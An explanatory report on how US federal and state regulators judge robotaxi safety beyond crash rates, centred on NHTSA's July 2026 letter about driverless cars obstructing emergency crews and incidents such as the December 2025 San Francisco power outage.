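# How US regulators judge robotaxi safety beyond crash rates, and the recall and enforcement powers they use

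## Who regulates robotaxis in the United States

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers and drives itself, with no human expected to take over. Several thousand operate on American streets in late 2026, and Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs most of them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the federal Department of Transportation, regulates the vehicles and their equipment, while the states write the traffic laws and decide which companies may operate on their roads.

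Public debate about robotaxi safety mostly concerns the crash rate, the number of crashes of a given kind per mile driven. Waymo reports a much lower rate than human drivers. NHTSA also acts on driving that has hurt nobody. In a July 2026 letter, announced in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, warned developers that a driverless car unable to deal safely with police, firefighters and ambulance crews is a danger to the public. The agency's power over such driving comes from a vehicle safety law that Congress passed in 1966, when every car had a human driver.

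### Automated driving and driver assistance

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving in a driverless car. Many new cars can also hold their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, but these features are driver assistance, which means a human must watch the road the whole time and step in when the system goes wrong.

Engineers and regulators classify driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, created by the standards body SAE International. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control as an example of Level 2. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain traffic or places, but the human must take back control when the car reaches its limits. Robotaxis are Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within the area and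 conditions that their developer has set. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could, but none is on sale.

For regulators, the important distinction is between Levels 3 and 4, because a licensed person in the car is responsible for the driving up to Level 3, but nobody in the car is at Level 4 or above. Zoldi's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* reports that Morrison made the same distinction at a conference in early 2026, saying that driver assistance depends on a person who intervenes when "things go weird", while an automated driving system handles the whole trip.

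Remote assistance staff advise a driverless car when its software is uncertain how to proceed. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per hundred rides, according to state data that Hubbard (2026) analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

### Who operates robotaxis, and how many

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. It plans to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). In September, it opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By late October, the service covered 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi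 Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

Waymo does not publish fleet sizes by city, but Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and a few dozen each in San Antonio and Denver (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). About half the fleet therefore operates in two Californian regions, which gives that state's regulators disproportionate influence. California also publishes better data than most states. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, by Hubbard's calculation. Nearly half of the miles its cars drove in the state that quarter were without a rider. Those miles also matter for safety, because an empty robotaxi can still block a fire engine.

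Tesla's robotaxi fleet is harder to measure. It includes the Model Y, an ordinary production car, and the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. In mid-November 2026, Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas state register and Waymo had 1,321, though a registered car may not yet be carrying anyone, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. By November 29, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, but riders had logged sightings of only 518, as Hale (2026) reports in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*.

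Miles driven are a better guide to scale than registrations. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but that Waymo was still driving about seven times as many miles a week nationwide. In early December, Tesla announced that it had reached 10 million autonomous miles but did not make clear whether that included driving under human supervision (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The Cybercab was then carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami on December 10.

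Zoox, which Amazon owns, is a distant third. It runs a box-shaped shuttle without driver controls. Until the summer of 2026, it could offer only free rides, in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas. It planned its first paid trips for August, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). In September it added its first airport service, also in Las Vegas, as Williams (2026) reported in *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*. News stories about Zoox often cite the number 2,500, which is the most vehicles it may deploy in a year under its federal permission, not the size of its fleet.

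### What Washington regulates and what the states regulate

For cars with human drivers, NHTSA sets safety standards for new vehicles and equipment, while the states license drivers, register cars, write and enforce traffic laws, and set the rules on insurance and liability. NHTSA set out this division of responsibilities for automated vehicles in a 2016 fact sheet, *AV Policy Section II*, and the Department of Transportation reaffirmed it in a September 2026 national strategy, as Fischer (2026) explains in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*.

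Federal regulators oversee vehicle equipment and states license drivers, but an automated driving system is both equipment and driver, so neither clearly has the job of deciding whether it drives well enough. In a public Q&A on *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Wisconsin's transport department says it is "undetermined" who licenses the automation in a self-driving car, though most states that allow such cars require a permit application before testing starts.

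States use permits to control where and how robotaxis operate. In mid-August 2026, California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, approved an expansion of Waymo's territory to 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego. Zoox has federal permission but must still meet each state's requirements before it can charge fares there. A state can quickly suspend a permit it has granted, but the suspension applies only in that state, while a federal recall covers every vehicle with the same fault nationwide.

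When a robotaxi breaks a traffic law, a state or city may treat the event as a violation, and NHTSA may treat it as evidence that the vehicle has a defect. Fischer highlights this second point from the September strategy. The federal agency cannot ticket a robotaxi for passing a stopped school bus, but it can investigate the software that made the vehicle do so.

This balance may not last. In July 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary federal pilot programme with authority to override state laws, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026). The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* listed how far any override would extend as still unresolved that summer.

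### Certification without approval

According to NHTSA, vehicle makers in the United States do not need a federal permit before they sell a new vehicle. Each maker certifies that its own vehicles meet every applicable standard. NHTSA can check vehicles after they go on the market and act against those that turn out to be unsafe. In many other countries, a government authority must approve a new type of vehicle before anyone can sell it.

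- A **federal safety standard** (in full, a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard) is a rule setting minimum performance for one aspect of a vehicle, such as its brakes, lamps, mirrors or airbags. NHTSA has issued dozens since the late 1960s. A maker may not sell a new vehicle that fails one unless the agency grants an exemption.
- A **defect investigation** is an inquiry into whether a vehicle has a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) runs it, often after complaints from owners or reports from police. The vehicle may meet every standard and still have a defect.
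- A **recall** is the maker's legal duty to report a safety defect or a failure to meet a standard, to notify owners, and to fix the problem free of charge. The maker can start one itself, and NHTSA can order one. For a robotaxi the fix is usually a software update, which the operator sends to its own fleet.

NHTSA says that its standards cover only a relatively small part of a vehicle. None yet covers how well an automated system drives, although the agency has begun work on the first standards that would. A Waymo car has a steering wheel and pedals, so it can meet all the existing standards. The law firm Sidley's briefing *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that most robotaxis now on the road likewise meet the standards and need no exemption. So no federal official had to judge their driving before they carried passengers.

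Vehicles without driver controls are harder to regulate under this system. In *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, Stan (2026) contrasts how two companies handled the problem in 2026. Tesla certified the vehicle itself, while Zoox first petitioned NHTSA for an exemption from parts of eight standards. NHTSA granted the exemption in July after concluding that the Zoox shuttle would be as safe as a vehicle that complied. It was the first exemption for a commercial robotaxi service, and it lasts two years, with oversight conditions that the agency can change as the technology develops.

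Tesla did not seek an exemption for the Cybercab. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service with a few of the cars in Austin and told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable standards. The agency opened an inquiry the same day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to a car without pedals or mirrors. Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but Rivers (2026) found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of its reply contains no information. Meanwhile, the company has continued to register Cybercabs and has taken them to a second city.

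NHTSA now expects a company seeking an exemption to describe its system's perception, its competence in emergencies and its dealings with first responders, according to Sidley's account of the agency's guidance. A company whose cars keep their steering wheels does not have to answer these questions in advance, even if its fleet is many times larger. How much the federal government learns about the driving beforehand therefore depends on whether the car has a steering wheel, which seems a poor proxy for risk.

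In Zoldi's account, Morrison called the general approach "elegant and effective" because new technology can reach the road without waiting for a regulator to catch up, and because the recall power applies whether or not a standard covers the problem. The second reason matters most for robotaxis. If NHTSA checks after deployment, it needs to learn of problems early. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. That requirement does not cover a car that stops in front of an ambulance if no crash occurs.

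### Morrison and the AV Framework

The Senate confirmed Jonathan Morrison as head of NHTSA in September 2025. He was the agency's first confirmed head since 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Auto Safety Chief Nominee Confirmed by US Lawmakers* (2025). His official biography, NHTSA's *Jonathan Morrison*, lists four years as the agency's chief counsel, then a post leading legal and regulatory work for Apple's Special Projects Group. It also lists a term as a director of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the developers' trade group.

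Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced the Automated Vehicle (AV) Framework in April 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework* (2025) lists its three principles: put the safety of current operations first, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enable commercial deployment. NHTSA's first actions under the framework were modest. It kept its crash-reporting order but reduced the paperwork, and it opened a previously import-only exemption programme to American-built vehicles.

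The larger task is rewriting standards that NHTSA drafted with a human driver in mind. The existing brake standard, for example, requires a control that a person works by hand or foot, which makes no sense in a car without a driver's seat. *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, describes NHTSA's June 2026 proposal to drop that requirement for vehicles without manual controls but keep the required stopping distances. The agency is also revising its standards for gear shifters, windscreen wipers, lamps and mirrors. Once these changes are complete, companies such as Zoox may no longer need exemptions.

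Changes of this kind need not make anyone less safe, since a car that stops in the same distance protects a pedestrian equally well with or without a brake pedal. The withdrawal of another proposal, AV STEP, is more concerning because the programme would have given outsiders some information about robotaxi operations beyond crash reports, though only from companies that chose to join. NHTSA proposed it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Participating developers would have reported to the agency and disclosed information to the public. NHTSA dropped the plan in June 2026, saying that the Framework and the wider exemption programme served its aims better.

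Morrison has responded to worries about lighter rules by promising enforcement. Sidley quotes him telling an industry symposium in July 2026 that NHTSA would combine policies that make room for innovation with "an unapologetic exercise of our oversight and enforcement authorities". The September strategy creates no binding duties, but it keeps defect investigations, recalls and crash reporting in force. When NHTSA proposed the new brake rule, it said it would keep using its defect powers against automated systems that drive unsafely while it develops standards for how they drive.

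## The July 2026 letter to driverless car developers

Morrison wrote to developers of driverless systems on July 8, about three weeks before his speech to the industry symposium. In the two-page letter, he told them that their cars were interfering with police, firefighters and ambulance crews, and called on them to focus their resources on fixing the problem immediately (NHTSA, 2026).

Morrison encourages the industry both before and after his complaint. He begins with what NHTSA has done for the industry and describes a "Goldilocks approach" of removing obstacles to new technology while focusing on safety. He ends by saying he looks forward to working with the companies. In its press release that day, NHTSA put his harshest sentence in the headline, then listed the safety standards it was rewriting to suit driverless cars.

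### The pattern of interference

Morrison wrote that over several months NHTSA had identified "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, which he called basic safety conditions.

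These failures can have different causes. A car that drives through a line of flares probably failed to detect or recognize them. A car that blocks an ambulance may have detected it but stopped because its software could not determine what to do next. The stopped car then obstructs the road, with nobody at the wheel to move it. Morrison raised this problem in a Bloomberg interview published a week later and carried in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He said people arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". His letter also says the technology must support the crews and "get out of the way", so a car that comes to a safe stop could still fall short.

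The letter refers to "multiple instances" but gives no count. NHTSA identified no specific incidents and did not name the companies it had written to, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Press reports are more specific. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents through March in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo car. Axios (2026) mentioned a Waymo car blocking an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin, and Reuters cited local reports of a Waymo car partly blocking fire engines in Dallas in late May.

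These reports make it credible that interference was recurring, but they do not show how often it happened relative to the number of emergencies the cars encountered. They also do not show whether it was becoming more common per mile, since Waymo's fleet was growing at the same time. NHTSA has much better figures for crashes. It received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June 2025, when the latest revision of its Standing General Order took effect, and the end of that year, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Before the order existed, the agency learned of such crashes haphazardly, from the media, police referrals and voluntary reports from companies. It presumably still learns of most interference that way, because the order covers only crashes.

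Morrison addressed the letter to all driverless developers, but Axios wrote in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) that there was "no mistaking that his target was Waymo". This is an inference, but a reasonable one, since Waymo runs most of the country's robotaxis and the emergency-scene incidents in the press coverage all involved its cars. It doesn't show whether Tesla's or Zoox's cars would do better if they had driven as many miles.

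### The comparison with human drivers

Morrison explained his concern by noting that every second matters to a crew answering a call. He wrote that this is why human drivers who impede emergency operations are "subject to fines and even jail time".

The comparison helps Morrison's case because laws of this kind punish the obstruction itself. Parking across the exit of a fire station is wrong even if the fire engine never touches the car, because it delays help to someone who may be several streets away. Morrison applied the same reasoning to driverless cars.

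The comparison also shows a gap in accountability, because a robotaxi has no driver to fine or jail, and the states, not NHTSA, write and enforce traffic law. Axios said it was unclear how the agency would punish a company for the same conduct. Morrison did not propose equivalent penalties for companies or explain what would replace a driver's fear of being fined.

### Functional insufficiency

Morrison writes that a car's inability to detect emergency scenes and respond appropriately "represents a functional insufficiency". He does not define "functional insufficiency", an established term in automotive engineering.

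It comes from ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022 on what engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with electrical and electronic faults, such as a sensor that dies or a chip that corrupts its data. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that remain when every part works as its designers intended. Under that standard, a functional insufficiency takes one of two forms:

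- An **insufficiency of specification** is a gap or mistake in the description of what the vehicle should do. For example, the designers might tell a car to wait in its lane when the road ahead is blocked, without allowing for firefighters who need that lane.
- A **performance insufficiency** is a limit on what the technology can do. For example, a camera system might be unable to pick out a flare through smoke.

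Either weakness can stay hidden until the car meets a triggering condition, the standard's term for a feature of the situation that sets off the dangerous behaviour. Developers following ISO 21448 look for such conditions, change the design or restrict where the vehicle operates, and test again. They also search for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of yet. They aim to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, since no developer can eliminate it.

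Morrison does not cite ISO 21448 or any other standard, so he may not have meant the term in exactly this sense, but the engineering meaning fits his argument. He had just written that a car that impedes an emergency vehicle has gone beyond "a minor software anomaly", and a company cannot excuse a functional insufficiency by showing that nothing was broken.

However, the phrase is not a legal finding. The letter does not use the words "defect" or "recall," and NHTSA left the phrase out of the key excerpts in its press release, which would be odd if it had meant to announce a legal conclusion.

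Morrison added that emergency scenes are not "edge cases", meaning rare or extreme situations at the margins of what a system can handle. He gave no figures, but the size of the fleets supports his claim. According to Fischer, the leading operators together provide hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. If only one ride in 10,000 met an emergency scene, their cars would meet dozens every week, even though an individual driver seldom meets one.

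Morrison's point seems to have been that encounters with emergencies are foreseeable, and they are, because emergencies are common as a class. A developer could fairly reply that the details of each one vary enormously. A burst gas main looks little like a police cordon, and officers may direct traffic in ways that contradict the signals, which makes the engineering harder.

### Crashes and other dangers

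The letter implies that a driverless car with few crashes can still be unsafe, though Morrison never makes that argument. He wrote that a driverless car unable to interact safely with first responders is "a danger to the general public", and none of the three kinds of failure he describes requires a collision. The letter does not discuss crash rates, and it mentions road deaths only as something that automated vehicles might reduce.

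The agency usually describes its work more in terms of crashes. In *Road Rules*, a speech at the CES technology show in Las Vegas, Morrison described its mission as saving lives, preventing injuries and reducing the economic costs of road crashes. The letter covers more than that description, because blocking an ambulance can lead to a death without any crash.

His remarks after the letter do not settle whether NHTSA considers a low crash rate insufficient evidence of safety. In the Bloomberg interview, he said NHTSA wanted to "set a bit of a mark" that blocking emergency crews was unacceptable, and he described planned rules that would test how driverless cars behave. When the U.S. Department of Transportation published its national strategy, he promised "strict safety oversight" but did not say what that would measure. NHTSA does not appear to have stated the broader view about crash rates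 since July. It is fairly clear, however, that the agency considers interference with emergency crews a safety problem whether or not there is a crash.

### What Morrison asked for

The letter contains no technical requirement and states no penalty. Morrison did not specify how quickly a car must clear a fire engine's path, how far away it must recognise a flare, or how soon a remote worker must answer a police officer's call. Fischer describes the letter as a call to action rather than a binding rule and notes that it defines no performance standard.

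Morrison wrote that NHTSA "will schedule meetings" with developers "by month's end to hear your solutions". Read literally, that obliges the agency to arrange meetings but sets no date by which any car must improve. In the Bloomberg interview, published on July 16, he said the meetings would take place in the coming weeks. News reports made the timetable sound stricter than it was. TNW's headline said NHTSA was demanding a fix by the end of July, while Axios reported that companies had until then to explain how they would fix the problem.

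The warning about enforcement is also open-ended. Morrison wrote that NHTSA had "already been active in this space" and would keep using its authority against developers that fail to address significant safety concerns, but he cited no case. By mid-July, NHTSA had not opened an investigation into interference with first responders, though Axios noted that it often opens investigations over similar concerns. The agency was already investigating Waymo over cars that passed stopped school buses, so the company had reason to take the warning seriously.

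Such a letter can still matter, because a developer whose car later blocks an ambulance will find it hard to argue that it did not know NHTSA considered this a safety problem. Sidley treats the letter as an example of the agency's increasing use of its "bully pulpit" alongside its formal powers. But publicity puts little pressure on a company that declines to respond, and NHTSA would have to open an investigation to compel answers.

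### The promised meetings and the companies' replies

There appears to be no public account of the July meetings. NHTSA's July 30 notice, which Morrison signed, lists the agency's recent dealings with the industry in some detail but does not mention the meetings. Whether they took place, who attended, and what the companies offered are unclear. They may well have happened, since regulators often meet companies without publishing a record.

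The notice shows that the subject was not new. Emergency responder interactions were one of nine discussion topics at NHTSA's November 2025 workshop on automated driving. In March 2026, Morrison spoke publicly with the chief executives of Waymo, Zoox and Aurora, a driverless truck company, and a workshop that afternoon considered how to make current operations safer. By July, the agency had been discussing emergency crews with the industry for more than seven months, so the public letter looks like an escalation.

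Waymo declined to comment to Axios and did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Axios, Reuters, Bloomberg and TNW stories included no response from Tesla, Zoox or the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the developers' trade group. The Eno Center for Transportation saw growing awareness in the industry that it needed better relations with first responders and city officials, but named no company that had changed its practices because of the letter.

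More is public about Zoox's preparations because the company had to apply for an exemption. The docket for NHTSA's *Zoox, Inc.– Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* includes training material for first responders, an emergency response guide and a rescue sheet. These are dated January 2026, so Zoox supplied them more than five months before the letter. They show that the company had planned for emergencies, but they are not evidence that the shuttle will recognise a flare.

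Amy Witherite, founder of a law firm, told Axios that Waymo calls each bad night an isolated incident, but that at some point a pattern becomes "a track record". She asked whether the cars had earned the right to keep operating on crowded streets.

### New guidance and a bill in Congress

NHTSA's main policy step on the subject after the letter was its July 30 announcement that it would update its technical guidance for driverless cars for the first time since 2017. The new guidance will cover interactions with emergency responders, remote assistance, and how a vehicle should behave after a crash. The July 8 press release had already listed the drafting as under way, so the update was not simply a response to the problem Morrison had described.

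NHTSA says in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* that it will release draft chapters one at a time, take comments for at least a year, and then combine the chapters into a final document. A finished version is therefore unlikely before the summer of 2027. Companies will not have to follow the guidance, but Sidley argues that it could indicate what NHTSA regards as an unreasonable risk, and so influence which companies the agency investigates.

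Soon afterward, the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) urged NHTSA in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) to address the difficulties that first responders had experienced in NACTO's member cities. These included being unable to move driverless cars quickly from emergency scenes, a problem Morrison had described in July.

The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, introduced in late July, would turn his request into law. Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, described it as building on the letter. According to Fischer, the bill would require operators to run a 24-hour emergency hotline and respond within 30 seconds. Authorities could order driverless cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours during an emergency, and operators would have two minutes to comply. Operators would also have to give every emergency agency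 in their region a guide to handling the vehicles and keep it up to date.

The bill would give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards for how the cars support emergency crews, and make violations subject to civil penalties. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief joined Mullin in promoting it. But the Eno Center thought Congress was unlikely to pass national rules for driverless passenger cars in the current session.

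## How driverless cars get in the way of emergency crews

To avoid obstructing emergency crews, a driverless car has to detect the emergency vehicles, recognise what kind of scene is ahead, follow directions from the people working there, and find a way out. The software can fail at any of these steps. When it does, the car usually stops and a remote worker tries to help. If that doesn't work, someone has to get in and drive the car away. At an emergency, this is often a police officer who has more urgent work to do.

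### Detecting and interpreting an emergency

A moving fire engine is the simplest case. The car's cameras detect the flashing lights and its microphones detect the siren, and software estimates the fire engine's position and direction. Buildings can reflect the sound and other traffic can hide the lights, so the estimate may be late or wrong. This matters because the car should pull over for a fire engine behind it but stop before an intersection that a fire engine is about to cross.

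Once crews have parked and started work, the car's software has to interpret a scene with no standard layout. A few cones may close one lane or the whole street. A driver who sees smoke, a parked fire engine and firefighters running out a hose understands that the road is closed, even without a sign. Software may recognise each of these and still not determine that the car should turn back.

In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over an empty hose line and was still stuck there after the hose filled with pressurised water. Matt Holmes, a battalion chief in the city's fire department, described the case to council members in April 2026 and said the car had compromised the firefighters' tactics and safety, The Austin Chronicle reported.

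Hand signals are harder still, because an officer directing traffic overrides the signs and lights. The software must work out who has that authority and whether a gesture is meant for this car or the one beside it. It may then have to send the car through a red light, which it must otherwise never do. Waymo (2024) listed "real-time response to first responder hand signals" among the features it had developed with help from emergency officials. But William White, an Austin police lieutenant, said at the April hearing that his department had seen driverless cars struggle with human traffic control since July 2023, and that the cars obeyed traffic signals more reliably than they obeyed officers. White gave no failure rate, so his account does not show how often the feature works. The problem was still occurring in November 2026, when a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get around police cars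 that were holding back traffic, according to *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026).

A car may also interpret the scene correctly but have no acceptable way out. Leaving might mean reversing, crossing a solid line or turning round between arriving engines, and developers have good reason to limit when their software does any of these. During a fire in Redwood City, California, a Waymo employee said the highway patrol had turned everyone round, but "unfortunately our car is not able to turn around". The employee wanted officers to drive the robotaxi away and find other transport for its passenger, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*.

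### Stopping as a fallback

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program a driverless car to stop and request remote assistance when its software cannot determine what to do. Engineers call the stable state the car is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition". Stopping is sensible in most situations because a stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over, and its passengers are usually safer than if it kept driving despite the uncertainty.

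However, the fallback mainly reduces the risk of a crash involving that car, without accounting for delays to others. A car that stops in the only open lane can block the street, though it would cause little trouble at the kerb.

In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked state regulators to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service citywide. It cited 911 calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic lanes for minutes or hours, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many people would not think to call 911 about a stationary car.

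Emergency crews had similar complaints about Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned. On June 9, 2023, a Cruise car stopped a block from a mass shooting that had wounded nine people in San Francisco's Mission District. Responders got past in the next lane, according to Streetsblog California's *Advocates Call On Congress to Put the Brakes*. Tracy McCray, president of the San Francisco police union, said that firefighters had encountered many such cars and that an unresponsive car took away seconds responders needed to reach victims.

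In August 2023, days after Cruise won permission to expand its commercial service to all hours, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, could at the time only suspend or revoke a permit. It instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. Cruise lost its driverless permit that October over a crash with a pedestrian and never resumed service, so the oldest complaints are weak evidence about the technology now on the road. But they show that companies and regulators knew about the problem three years before NHTSA's letter.

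### What remote assistants can and cannot do

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) explains that Waymo's remote assistants do not directly control the cars.

California's rules distinguish remote assistants, who give the car information, advice or a new goal, from remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time. For example, an assistant might confirm that a lane is closed, and the software would then plan and steer a route around it. This avoids the danger of steering a car over a mobile connection that may lag or drop out, but an assistant who sees that a car must move immediately may not be able to make it move.

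Remote help takes time, because a worker has to look at the camera images, understand the scene and reply. The reply can also be wrong. In January 2026, a remote assistant incorrectly told a Waymo car in Austin that it could pass a stopped school bus, according to a preliminary federal report described by The Texas Tribune (2026).

In early 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Axios reported that about half were in the Philippines and that a separate US team handled serious events such as contact with the police. One assistant for every 40 or so cars can be plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once.

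The arrangement fails when too many cars need help at once. As an illustration, suppose that 70 assistants each need two minutes to deal with a request. Together they can handle 35 a minute, so if 30 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 50 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 15 a minute, and after half an hour a new request would take about 13 minutes to reach an assistant. A car that would have paused briefly could then block the road for much longer. Cars waiting in traffic lanes can also obstruct the cars behind them, which then need help too.

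Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, began an inquiry into remote assistance at seven driverless vehicle companies in February 2026. In a letter to Morrison on March 31, Markey (2026) reported that the companies had refused to disclose how often remote workers intervened. He found that they differed in where they based these workers, what qualifications they required and how much connection delay they allowed. He accepted that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup, but asked NHTSA to investigate it because nobody outside the companies could tell how much the cars relied on it.

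California's count of Waymo's remote assistance sessions now fills part of that gap, but it doesn't show how long a car waits for an answer when several things go wrong at once, which is what matters most in an emergency.

### The San Francisco power outage of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant first, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was small. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in already congested streets.

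Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Waymo had fewer cars than that in the city, and one car could stop repeatedly, so the figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars in some accounts, including one by SFCTA, is probably a misreading. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

The consequences for emergency crews were the most serious on record. SFCTA found that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered them. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

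Waymo wrote that it had paused the service and parked its cars so they would not obstruct emergency vehicles at the height of the recovery. That pause came too late or did not work for the ambulance and the two fire crews. Koopman blamed management rather than the cars' software. Each car that requested confirmation was doing what Waymo had designed it to do, but the company had not planned for hundreds of cars doing so at once.

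The outage also took down mobile phone networks in places, which cut some cars off from the remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake, flood or fire. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult when the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

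Waymo promised a software update that would give its cars information about power outages, so they could cross junctions with dark traffic lights after fewer checks. At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, it apologised for the disruption and described further changes, including more training for its hotline staff. It would not tell the city supervisors how many remote workers it had for each car, how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have enough staff to respond faster. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said the episode showed a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance.

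The promised update dealt with dark traffic lights, but cars can become stranded in other ways, including by a flat battery, which a remote assistant's advice cannot fix. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco during the holiday fireworks, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026).

### When responders have to move the car

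Waymo's cars have ordinary controls, so a responder can drive one away once it has left automated mode. Typically, the responder speaks to a remote worker through the car's speakers or by phone, proves who they are, and waits for the worker to release the car.

One of the takeovers that TechCrunch counted happened during the mass shooting in Austin's nightlife district at about 2 am on March 1, 2026. A Waymo car that was picking up a passenger nearby stopped across a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to find another route. The Texas Tribune reported that a police officer drove the car into a parking garage within two minutes of reaching it. A spokesperson for the local ambulance service confirmed in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) that the car had "briefly" interfered with one ambulance but had not significantly affected patient care.

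Early reports left out a second blockage, which may have been worse. At the hearing eight weeks later, Holmes said firefighters had set up an ambulance corridor a few blocks away, where they found four or five Waymo cars stacked at a junction with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police tried to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after responders had reached Waymo's remote staff. The Austin Chronicle reported no harm to patients from the first blockage but gave no similar assurance about the second.

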